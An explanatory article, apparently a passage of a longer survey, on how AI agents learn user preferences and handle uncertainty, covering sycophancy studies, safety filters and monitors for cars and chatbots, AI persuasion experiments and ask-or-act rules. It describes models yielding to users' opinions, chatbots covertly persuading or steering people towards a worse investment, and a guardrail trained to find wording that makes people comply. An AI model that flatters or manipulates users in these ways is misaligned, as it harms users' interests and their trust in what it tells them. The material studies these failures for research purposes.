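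Much of that gain may not come from tailoring to the individual user. For five of the users, the researchers also applied adjustments learned from other users. A user's own adjustment beat these by only 32 to 105 Elo points, which means winning about 55% to 65% of comparisons. Elo ratings from different sets of comparisons aren't exactly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that many of the learned changes would please most of the simulated users.

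Unlike a fixed hypothesis set, UPSHIFT can pick up a preference that nobody thought to list. But it doesn't estimate whether it has understood the user, and nobody can read the learned adjustment as a statement about the user. Because the traveller has only one medical appointment, a method that averages across conversations and keeps only what recurs would treat their need for sleep as noise. Even if it did learn the need, it might apply it to a holiday on which the traveller would happily fly overnight to save money. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjustment cannot choose between preferences that conflict from one task to another.

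An assistant therefore has to record how broadly a correction applies. "I need to sleep before seeing a doctor" applies to this trip and perhaps to others like it. A request to stop using tables probably applies until the user says otherwise.

### Preferences and facts

An agent can learn the wrong thing from a correction, and it can also yield too readily to what the user says. Wang and colleagues note that users may favour flattery or unwarranted confidence, and an agent that learns from every reaction will learn to supply them.

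Yielding is hard to measure because a user's opinion is often real evidence, so a model that changes its mind when a user disagrees may be reasoning well. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate yielding from good reasoning by asking a model for the same probability with no opinion attached, with the opinion of a named third party, and with the same opinion coming from the user. If the probability moves more in the third case than in the second, the difference depends on who holds the opinion. Their questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture.

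When asked directly, all six models tested moved further for the user than for the third party. If the third party's view brought each model to 50%, the user's view would bring Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to about 52%, and the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, to about 76%. These are small models that newer ones have replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to how far a current assistant yields. The method is still useful because it checks whether a model's answers are consistent, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

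Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with what Bayes' rule required, given the model's other stated probabilities. Yielding to the user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had reacted too strongly to the evidence. When a model had reacted too weakly, yielding usually moved it closer to the right figure by accident, so flattering the user could make an assistant look more rational.

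Their experiments cover beliefs, not preferences, and the traveller knows more about whether they want to sleep than about when a flight lands. People do sometimes misstate what they want, and *PreferenceScene* (2026) tests a room-design system on this with simulated users who request, for example, a wall colour they don't want. But an assistant that discounted stated preferences as heavily as doubtful facts would be exhausting to use. Some facts are also about the user's own life, and the comparison with a third party suits those facts less well.

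| The traveller says | Who is likely to know best | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| "I want a night's sleep first" | The traveller | Add it to the user model |
| "My appointment is at nine" | The traveller | Normally accept it |
| "That flight lands after my appointment" | The airline's timetable | Check, and report what it finds |

For claims that the assistant can't check, it helps to record how sure the user sounds. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, gave models suggested answers with different degrees of stated confidence. The models' accuracy fell as more of the suggestions were wrong, so they were not pushing back enough. The researchers then improved their estimates of whether a model was right by accounting for whether the user had made a suggestion and the user's stated confidence. On factual questions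 with users who were right 75% of the time, the adjusted estimate explained 7.3% of the variation in correctness, up from 2.6% without the adjustment. With users who were right only 25% of the time, the adjustment hardly helped.

A model can make mistakes when it sorts corrections into preferences and facts. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), human annotators check how a model sorts feedback, and their guidelines warn against dismissing an objective error as a matter of taste or treating a personal request as something every user would want. A single reply can also contain both kinds. When the traveller says "No, that gets in too late for my appointment", the assistant should keep the requirement to arrive in time and check the date. If it accepts the whole sentence, it will rule out flights that would have suited them, and if it only corrects the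 date, it may forget that arriving on time matters.

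## Planning for more responses when the agent influences the person

An agent that learns from people's reactions has to account for its own influence on them. The drone's human model doesn't, which would be a serious problem at a roundabout, where each driver watches the other before deciding whether to go.

### A driver who may give way

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied an automated car that merges into a roundabout while a human driver approaches. A planner chooses the car's path, and a separate safety monitor takes over when a collision is close. The monitor relies on an unsafe set, which contains every situation in which the human driver could cause a collision however well the car responded.

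In a simplified example with invented numbers, the car needs two seconds to merge, and the driver is approaching at 10 metres per second.

| The worst the driver might do | Distance the driver covers | Gaps in the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 26 metres | 26 metres or less |
| Hold the same speed | 20 metres | 20 metres or less |
| Slow down gently | 16 metres | 16 metres or less |

A gap of 22 metres is unsafe if the driver might speed up, and safe otherwise. So the size of the unsafe set depends on which manoeuvres the car guards against. The general formula is:

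safety margin = max over the car's manoeuvres of (min over the driver's manoeuvres of the smallest distance to a collision)

The calculation assumes that the car picks its best manoeuvre and the driver picks the one that is worst for the car. A situation is unsafe if the resulting margin is zero or less. In the example, the car has only one manoeuvre, so the margin for a given gap depends on the driver. With a 22-metre gap, it is −4 metres if the driver might speed up and +2 metres if the driver will at worst hold the same speed. The full calculation uses the cars' relative position, relative heading and speeds over the next two seconds.

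A monitor that guards against everything a driver could physically do will interrupt many merges that the driver would have allowed. To rule out unlikely responses, the car needs a human model that accounts for the car's influence on the driver. In the model Tian and colleagues use, the driver is either a follower or a leader. A follower sees where the car is going and chooses the best response, often slowing down. A leader chooses first and expects the car to adapt. In both roles, the driver is noisily rational and cares about speed, comfort, keeping to the lane, making progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving.

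The car can't observe the driver's role, and the driver may not fit either one. It therefore keeps a weight for each combination of role and β (0.1, 1 or 20), as the drone did for goal and β. If the driver slows to let the car in, weight shifts toward a follower with a high β. If neither role explains what the driver does, weight shifts toward a low β.

Next, the car uses these weights to calculate an average probability for each candidate manoeuvre, and it drops any with a probability of 0.1% or less. The monitor guards against the whole range from the hardest braking to the hardest acceleration that remain. When confidence falls, the probabilities even out, so dropped manoeuvres rise above the cut-off again and the unsafe set grows back towards its full size.

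This cut-off works only if it suits the length of the list. Suppose a well-fitting model gives speeding up zero probability, while a badly fitting one makes every manoeuvre equally likely. The table shows how much weight on low confidence puts speeding up back on the list.

| Manoeuvres on the list | Speeding up returns when the weight on low confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
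| 500 | 50% |
| 2,000 | It never returns |

Even complete distrust of the model gives each of 2,000 manoeuvres only a 0.05% chance, so the rule would drop the manoeuvres it should restore. Nakamura and Bansal avoid this by keeping the central range of steering and acceleration that holds a fixed share of the probability. That range widens as β falls, however finely one divides it. The choice between the two methods would matter a great deal for a language agent, because a user can reply in far more than 2,000 ways.

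### What the two parts of the model contribute

Tian and colleagues tested the monitor against three simulated drivers. One followed the model, one followed it with some noise, and one was distracted and kept the same speed and steering whatever the car did. They ran 20 interactions with each driver at a roundabout and 20 on a highway, where the car had to change lanes. The figures are the average number of time steps per run in which the monitor overrode the planner.

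| Simulated driver | Roundabout, guarding against everything | Roundabout, using confidence | Highway, guarding against everything | Highway, using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Fits it with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With a driver who fitted the model, the monitor interfered far less, and the car scored about 28% better on its own goals at the roundabout. With the distracted driver, the monitor went back to guarding against almost everything. None of these runs ended in a collision, but there were few of them. If the true collision rate with the distracted driver were 5%, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing no collisions in 40 runs.

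The researchers then removed one part of the model at a time. Without the confidence estimate, the car relied on the leader–follower model even when the driver was distracted. It overrode the planner in only 11.3 time steps per run, and its collision rate at the roundabout was 25%.

The other version kept the confidence estimate but used a human model that ignored the car's influence, as the drone's does. It never collided, but with a driver who fitted the full model it overrode the planner in 24.7 time steps, slightly more than the monitor that guarded against everything. Confidence stayed low because the simple model couldn't explain how the driver kept adjusting to the car. The car therefore lost nearly all the benefit of having a human model, which is some evidence that a low β won't make up for everything a simple model leaves out.

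These drivers were easy cases because the cooperative one behaved exactly as the car's model assumed and the distracted one never cooperated. A driver who slows down and then changes their mind would be a harder test, because the car would already have shrunk its unsafe set.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. Their monitor's unsafe sets were significantly smaller than the full ones, and it flagged fewer interactions as unsafe, though it still flagged some situations that human drivers had accepted. The replay shows that the monitor is less cautious than the traditional kind on realistic driving, but it can't test influence because the recorded drivers could not react to anything the monitor would have done.

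### From a roundabout to a conversation

Messages that look harmless can also lead to harm in a conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help making food. The chatbot tells the child to put the ingredients in a bowl and microwave it. No sentence in the exchange is dangerous by itself, but following the instructions is dangerous if the child chose a metal bowl.

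Bajcsy and Fisac model the conversation as a feedback loop. Each message from the agent changes what the user believes and does, each response from the user changes the agent's internal picture of the situation, and both change the world. Failures are states, such as injury or financial ruin, in which a critical need goes unmet. They separate these needs from ordinary preferences, which the agent should satisfy as well as it can but may trade off against one another.

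They then adapt a device from control engineering, the safety filter, which has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid failure and ignores the task;
- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the agent's next action;
- an intervention rule, which lets the action through if the check succeeds and replaces it if not.

The monitor's margin, like the car's, measures how close the conversation could come to failure if the user behaved in the most harmful way that the designers consider plausible. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filter keeps the agent out of failure, whatever the agent is trying to do, if the agent starts in a state that the monitor correctly classifies as safe and the user stays within the plausible behaviour. A poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often but doesn't break the proof.

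In the microwave example, whether a message is safe depends on which of the child's behaviours are listed as plausible. If the child will always report back before turning on the microwave, "take a bowl" is safe, because the chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of. If the child might go ahead alone, the chatbot has to specify a microwave-safe bowl at once. If the child might use a metal bowl even after being told this, no message is safe, and staying silent isn't safe either.

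A car can accelerate only so hard, which limits what a human driver can do. An automated car can therefore stop relying on its model of the driver and still guard against everything the driver could physically do. But a user in a conversation can write anything, misunderstand anything and do almost anything afterwards, so a filter that guarded against every possible response would block nearly every message the assistant could send.

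Someone therefore has to decide which responses to leave out. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could exclude reckless behaviour, such as a user knowingly doing something harmful. But the agent has to judge whether the user knows the consequences, and it may be wrong. An agent that wrongly infers that the child knows about metal in microwaves will remove the metal bowl from the list of responses it plans for. The proof has the same weakness, because it covers failures as the agent perceives them. An assistant that has no information about the traveller's appointment can satisfy every condition of the proof even if the traveller misses the appointment.

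Bajcsy and Fisac also propose using a language model to generate varied possible user responses. This would probably catch the metal bowl. But if the generator produces a certain response 1% of the time, 100 samples will miss it about 37% of the time, and if it never produces that response, more samples won't help. An agent could generate a wider range of users when its confidence in its user model falls, which would be the closest equivalent to what the car does. But it would still be relying on a language model's representation of people.

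An agent's own actions are easier to limit than a person's responses. Nobody can list everything a traveller might do after reading a message, but an assistant that can spend at most £200 can't lose more than that by booking the wrong flight. The spending limit doesn't prevent other harms, such as a lost night's sleep.

### A guardrail that learns how to persuade

When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote their proposal, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built one that reads text and tested it in three simulations. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate how close an agent would come to failure and to choose a safer action when necessary. They trained it on outcomes in the simulations, such as crashes, rather than on whether a message looked dangerous.

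In the first simulation, the model steered a car past obstacles using descriptions of the road. It reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that could see the simulator's exact state. GPT-5, now an old model, managed 40% with minimal reasoning and no special training. A serious weakness of the filter's monitor was that it overestimated how often its fallback could recover. It correctly identified 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't.

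In the second simulation, a shopping agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. The filter and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the filter's small model without the training succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to say much about how the three compare.

The third simulation is the most relevant to conversation because the agent could only give advice. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played the driver, either with no particular personality or as someone who listened only to advice that seemed urgent. The filter gave advice when its monitor classified the driver's intended action as dangerous.

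| Simulated driver | Reached the goal alone | Reached it with advice | Failed alone | Failed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular personality | 45% | 64% | 55% | 25% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26% | 42% | 68% | 57% |

The advice helped, though the filter intervened at 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. Pandya and colleagues put the correct action in the filter's prompt, so the filter only had to find words that would make the driver act. With the driver who wanted urgency, it stressed the danger of the obstacle and put its instruction in capital letters.

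This steering is welcome when there really is an obstacle ahead, but the training rewards any wording that gets the person to do what the filter classifies as safe. If an assistant wrongly inferred that its user needed the overnight flight, the same training would make it better at arguing for that flight. Bajcsy and Fisac warned that tools for reasoning about feedback loops could help someone build systems that manipulate their users, and a misreading could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

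Pandya and colleagues also left out the original proposal's planning for the worst plausible response. Their filter learned from one fixed simulated driver at a time, so it prepared for how that driver usually responds. It doesn't estimate whether a real person resembles the simulated one. Training also needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, and for many kinds of conversation nobody has one.

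### When the user goes along

When an assistant influences a user, it changes the evidence about its user model as well as the outcome. Suppose the assistant is 50% sure that its model is right. If the model is right, the user accepts the flight the assistant recommends 90% of the time. If the model is wrong, the user accepts 20% of the time when the flight appears in a plain list, but 60% of the time when the assistant argues for it. The assistant argues for each flight, and the user accepts.

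| Acceptances in a row | The assistant's confidence if it ignores its own influence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 69% |
| 3 | 99% | 77% |

About one in five misread users would accept three times in a row, leaving the assistant almost certain it had understood them. The user model has become self-confirming, meaning its predictions come true because the agent acts on them.

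Ignoring influence had the opposite effect at the roundabout, where the simple model didn't predict that drivers would make room. The model seemed to fit badly when they did, so the car became too cautious. A user model already predicts that the user will accept a well-matched flight, so it seems to fit well when the user accepts, and the assistant becomes too sure. β will be high in this case, so a builder can't rely on a low β to expose the mistake.

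A user model can also confirm itself without any persuasion. Once the travel assistant believes that the traveller avoids the first airline, it stops offering that airline. The traveller never gets the chance to prove the assistant wrong by accepting one of the airline's daytime flights.

In principle, Tian and colleagues' method of including the agent's behaviour in the prediction also works for persuasion. The assistant should calculate the probability of a reply given both what the user wants and what the assistant has just said. To do this, it needs to know how strongly its words affect people who would otherwise have said no.

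### How far conversation moves people

The effect can be large when the AI is trying to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a policy question with an AI system or a human persuader. On average, talking to the AI moved their agreement about 14 points further on a 100-point scale than chatting about an unrelated topic did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved it about 8 points. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

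The effect extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to a human debater's message length and typing speed. Under those limits, it did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. For a travel assistant, this suggests that a user's acceptance of a recommendation is weaker evidence after a page of reasons than after a single line, though the experiments did not involve such recommendations.

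Much of the change in opinion was temporary. When participants answered again 5 to 10 months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. But a user who buys a ticket in the same conversation acts before the effect can fade.

An AI has much less influence when it has to wait for a topic to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a purpose-built chatbot. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

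One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. The chatbot also argued briefly, raising the policy in passing and at most once in a relevant conversation.

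An assistant recommending a flight doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up flights, because the user has already asked about them. In that respect, it is more like the open conversation than the quiet campaign. But neither experiment tested whether the AI misread users. The researchers told the AI which position to argue for and measured how much people's views changed, not what the AI concluded about people from their agreement.

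Ordinary advice can also change what people do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their spending. The assistant mostly recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their understanding of economic concepts. An agent that saw these people spend less afterwards could easily conclude that they were thrifty.

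The danger is clearest when one option is plainly worse. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Nobody prefers less money for the same investment, so the extra choices of the worse fund reflect the chatbot's influence rather than what the investors wanted.

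### Weak signs of agreement

A lack of objections is no better evidence than a choice, because people seem to object less when they think they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies saw an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless.

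So a traveller may let a wrong assumption pass because correcting it seems useless. The traveller might object more often after seeing the assistant change its plans in response to an earlier objection, though Tomaino's account does not cover this.

Users' ratings have a similar problem, because users may be quite satisfied with an agent that has served them badly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. People the AI had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than people it had tried to talk out of one did, and they also reported more trust in AI.

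Telling people about the influence may reduce it. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them cut its effect by 6.8 points. In the fund experiment, however, telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. An assistant that has misread its user differs from both cases because it has no hidden intention to reveal, but it can usefully disclose the assumption behind its recommendation.

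A builder could also measure the influence directly. For a random share of low-stakes requests, the assistant would list suitable options in random order without recommending any, and record what users chose. If users pick a certain kind of flight 50% of the time from the plain list and 85% of the time when the assistant recommends it, much of the agreement comes from the recommendation. The builder can use this comparison to decide how much to discount the next acceptance, though it is an average across users and can't identify which of them the recommendation swayed.

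## Choosing whether to act, ask or leave the decision to the user

A drone that loses confidence in its human model can nearly always give the person more room, but a travel assistant has no similarly safe option. If it books the flight, the traveller may arrive exhausted. If it asks another question, the traveller may stop using it, and if it waits, the last seat on a daytime flight may sell. Leaving the decision to the traveller can also lead to a bad choice if they have misread the arrival date.

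A seemingly cautious default usually reduces one kind of error but increases another. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate whether users were under 18 and, when unsure, give them the version meant for teenagers. This protects teenagers who would otherwise be treated as adults, but adults mistaken for teenagers have to prove their age to get the full version back. Whether this default is a good choice depends on how bad each error is and how often it happens. A travel assistant has to make the same comparison for each action.

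### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant's best guess about what the user wants is right with probability p. Acting on a right guess gains G, and acting on a wrong one loses L. The assistant could instead ask a question that settles the matter, at a cost of c in the user's time and patience, and then act correctly:

value of acting now = p × G − (1 − p) × L

value of asking first = G − c

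Asking is better when (1 − p)(G + L) > c. G and L are added because an assistant that guesses wrong misses the gain G and also incurs the loss L. The table uses p = 0.9, G = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Loss if wrong (L) | (1 − p)(G + L) | Better choice | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | Act | 67% |
| 5 | 0.6 | Ask | 92% |
| 50 | 5.1 | Ask | 99% |

For example, booking the wrong ticket does little harm if the traveller can cancel it for free, but more if it is non-refundable. An assistant that is 90% sure of what the traveller wants should book the first kind of ticket and ask before booking the second. It can also avoid asking by taking a different action, such as holding a fare overnight instead of buying it.

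The assistant can also leave the decision to the user. If doing nothing is worth zero, asking makes sense only when c is below G, and acting makes sense only when p is above L ÷ (G + L). Suppose the traveller is driving, so c is 2, which is above G. If L is 5, the assistant should book if it is more than 83% sure and otherwise wait until the traveller is free to decide.

The rule accounts for model confidence through p. Suppose the assistant assigns 95% probability to its most likely hypothesis, but only a 60% chance that its user model fits this traveller. If a badly fitting model leads to a wrong booking, p is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. With an L of 5, the expected loss from a mistake is about 2.6, far more than the loss from asking a question. An assistant that used only the 95% would calculate an expected loss of 0.3 and book the flight.

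The rule overstates the value of asking because it assumes that the answer always resolves the assistant's uncertainty. If a question works only some of the time and otherwise tells the assistant nothing, its benefit shrinks in proportion. In the middle row of the table, a question that works less than about 83% of the time isn't worth asking. "Would you prefer a different airline?" might fail this test with the traveller who wants to sleep, because they would truthfully answer that they don't mind.

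The closest published counterpart to this rule comes from robots that pick up food for people with limited mobility. Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies*, describe a robot built from separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning, each with its own confidence score. The robot picks a module that might be at fault and decides whether to ask the person about it. In one version, it stops asking and acts when:

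confidence after a person's answer − module's current confidence < λ × cost of asking

With λ at 1, a question that would raise confidence from 60% to 95% is worth asking if the penalty for asking is 0.2, but not if it is 0.4. The penalty can change over time, so a builder could set it higher for the fifth question of a meal than for the first. In studies that included people with real mobility limitations, the framework helped the robot recover from failures more often and reduced its users' workload.

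This condition has no equivalent of L, and the wider framework treats every failed attempt as equally bad. That is reasonable for a robot that can try again to pick up the same piece of food. A travel assistant needs L because its mistakes range from a wasted search to a missed appointment.

### Keeping every plausible interpretation

The rule also needs a trustworthy p, and a language model's self-reported confidence is a poor source of one. A prediction set avoids this problem by using past cases to measure how low the model sometimes rates the right answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, in a method called KnowNo. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter.

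1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model labels the choices with letters and gives each letter a probability. Rating whole sentences would penalise long descriptions just for being long.
3. The robot keeps every choice whose rating reaches a cut-off.
4. If one choice is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person.

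The model rated the plastic bowl at 0.44, the metal bowl at 0.41, and the other two steps at 0.08 and 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.21, both bowls stayed in the set, so the robot asked which one the person meant. Always taking the top choice would have worked here, but the plastic bowl led by only 0.03.

The cut-off comes from conformal calibration. Suppose the builder of a travel assistant wants the set to contain the right interpretation 85% of the time and has 19 old requests whose meaning someone has confirmed. For each request, the builder notes the rating that the assistant gave to the right interpretation. The builder then sorts the 19 ratings from highest to lowest and uses the 17th as the cut-off.

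This works because a new request of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions among the old ones. Its right interpretation therefore has at least a 17 in 20 (85%) chance of being rated at or above the cut-off. With N old requests and a permitted error rate of ε, the builder counts down to position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If the 17th rating is 0.25, the assistant might build this set for the traveller's request:

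| Interpretation | Rating | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the cheapest flight that lands before the appointment | 0.55 | Yes |
| Wants to arrive the evening before | 0.30 | Yes |
| Wants to avoid the first airline | 0.15 | No |

Two interpretations remain, so the assistant asks whether the traveller wants to arrive the evening before.

The guarantee holds even if the ratings aren't accurate probabilities. If a model often gives the right interpretation a low rating, the cut-off falls, the sets grow and the agent asks more, so the user's answers make up for the model's errors. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced PaLM 2, the Google model in their main tests, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content. Both models are now very old. In the kitchen tasks, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time with either model, just above the target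 of 85%, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

Even the better model needed a lot of help. In a test where a robot sorted food according to preferences it only partly knew, 76% of its plans were right with help, against a target of 75%, and 41% were right without it. The robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen test, 87% of the robot's plans were right, but it completed only 76% of its tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a good plan.

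Errors add up in tasks with several steps. An agent that is right 85% of the time at each of five independent steps gets all five right only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest rating the right choice receives at any step. This also accounts for how each action changes the situation the robot faces next.

The set does not depend on what is at stake. At a single 85% setting, the assistant would ask about the traveller's request both before running a free search and before buying a ticket. Under the ask-or-act rule, with G at 1 and c at 0.5, an assistant that was really 55% sure should run the search without asking, since a bad search loses almost nothing, but should ask before any action with an L above about 0.11. A builder could get closer to this rule by setting a stricter target for purchases than for searches.

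### When no option is right

KnowNo's fifth choice lets the language model reject everything it has suggested. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes more use of this option. Its robot arm samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each, and a language model describes the outcomes. A model then rates how well each description matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice, and calibration turns the ratings into a set of options.

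| What the set contains | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks what the person wants |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to guide the arm, then learns from the correction |

The distinction matters because asking the user to choose left or right is useless if the robot can't do either, and guiding the arm by hand wastes the user's effort if a one-word answer would have been enough.

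Yuan and colleagues also changed how the model produces its ratings. In their example, a person says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole. So the researchers first have it list what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, then rate the options separately under each meaning:

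rating of an option = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

If the model assigns a 15% chance to the person being left-handed, most of that 15% goes to "none of the above", because no sampled movement reaches the left-hand hole. This method gave the best balance between including the right options and asking few questions. When prompted to reason step by step instead, the model treated almost every instruction as ambiguous and asked about it. The model still has to suggest the possible meanings itself, so the method would help the traveller only if sleep were among its suggestions.

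The researchers tested the robot on putting a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block in one of two holes. Each figure is the success rate over 20 instructions.

| | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best-rated option | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Can ask questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Can ask, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

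Asking helped mainly with ambiguous instructions. With clear ones, the gain was only one instruction out of 20 in each task. The final success rate averaged 85% for the cup, matching the target, but only about 73% for the block. Yuan and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the difficulty of predicting what happens when the block touches the hole. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes are accurate.

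A language agent can't usually retrain itself in the middle of a conversation, but it can respond to "none of the above" with an open question. For example, the assistant could ask the traveller "What would make one of these flights work for you?" instead of "Cheaper or faster?", which only offers a choice between two things that don't matter to them. The traveller can then mention the appointment, and the assistant can add the new explanation to its user model.

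### Users unlike the earlier ones

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose 90% of an assistant's past users were going on holiday and 10% were travelling for medical reasons. If the set contains the right interpretation for 90% of the holidaymakers and 40% of the medical travellers, the overall rate is 85%. The guarantee holds, but the assistant usually misses what the medical travellers want. If the calibration requests came only from holidaymakers, the guarantee doesn't apply to medical travellers.

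The number of calibration cases matters too. With 19 cases, the true long-run rate would typically be about 8 points above or below 85%, depending on which cases the builder collected. With 400, the difference would be about 2 points. Ren and colleagues used 400 and set a stricter cut-off to have a 99% chance of meeting their target. Yuan and colleagues used 80, and they recalibrate after retraining the robot because the cut-off was based on its earlier options. An assistant would also need recalibrating if its underlying language model changed.

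Model confidence could help here because it concerns the individual user. If the traveller keeps giving replies that the user model thought unlikely, they may well differ from the people in the calibration data, and the assistant should stop treating a set with one interpretation as permission to act. β would then determine when the assistant relies on the prediction set. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested this combination, and it would have the weaknesses of both methods. For example, neither check would flag a traveller whose first refusal fits the airline hypothesis perfectly.

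### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Collecting calibration cases takes work, so many builders will start with a prompt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between two sources of uncertainty. An agent may be unsure because a shop sells forty similar shirts, or because the user said "find me a shirt" and left out the size. The agent should search more carefully in the first case and ask for the size in the second.

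Matsnev's prompt has the agent give two numbers at every step. The first, request uncertainty, is 0 if the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent gives this number before it picks an action, and must ask for clarification if it is 0.5 or more. It then gives the second number, a separate rating of its confidence in the action.

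To test the prompt, Matsnev took 100 shopping tasks and 100 simulated household tasks and removed details from half the tasks in each set. A shopping request might no longer specify a colour, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The table shows the share of vague requests that each model asked about, and the share of its questions that were about a vague request.

| Model | Shopping: vague requests it asked about | Shopping: questions that were needed | Household: vague requests it asked about | Household: questions that were needed |
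|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

These results are mostly better than those the same models achieved with one confidence score. Average F1, which is higher when an agent catches vague requests without questioning clear ones, rose from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 for household tasks. But half of the requests were vague, so an agent that asked at random would be right to ask about half the times it did. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B were right less often than that. The newer models that have replaced several of these may ask better questions, but a builder can't assume that a strong model will ask at the right times.

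The extra instructions also lowered GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of simulated websites from 32% with the simpler prompt to 19%, although these tasks contained no deliberately vague requests. Matsnev read cases where only the simpler prompt succeeded and found agents that spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and very little on the task. The average drop across all the models and tests was small, from 28.6% to 27%.

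The threshold strongly affected how often some models asked questions. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 went from asking about 48% of vague household requests to 4%. The model had presumably rated most of the requests it stopped asking about close to 0.5, one of the three values the prompt describes.

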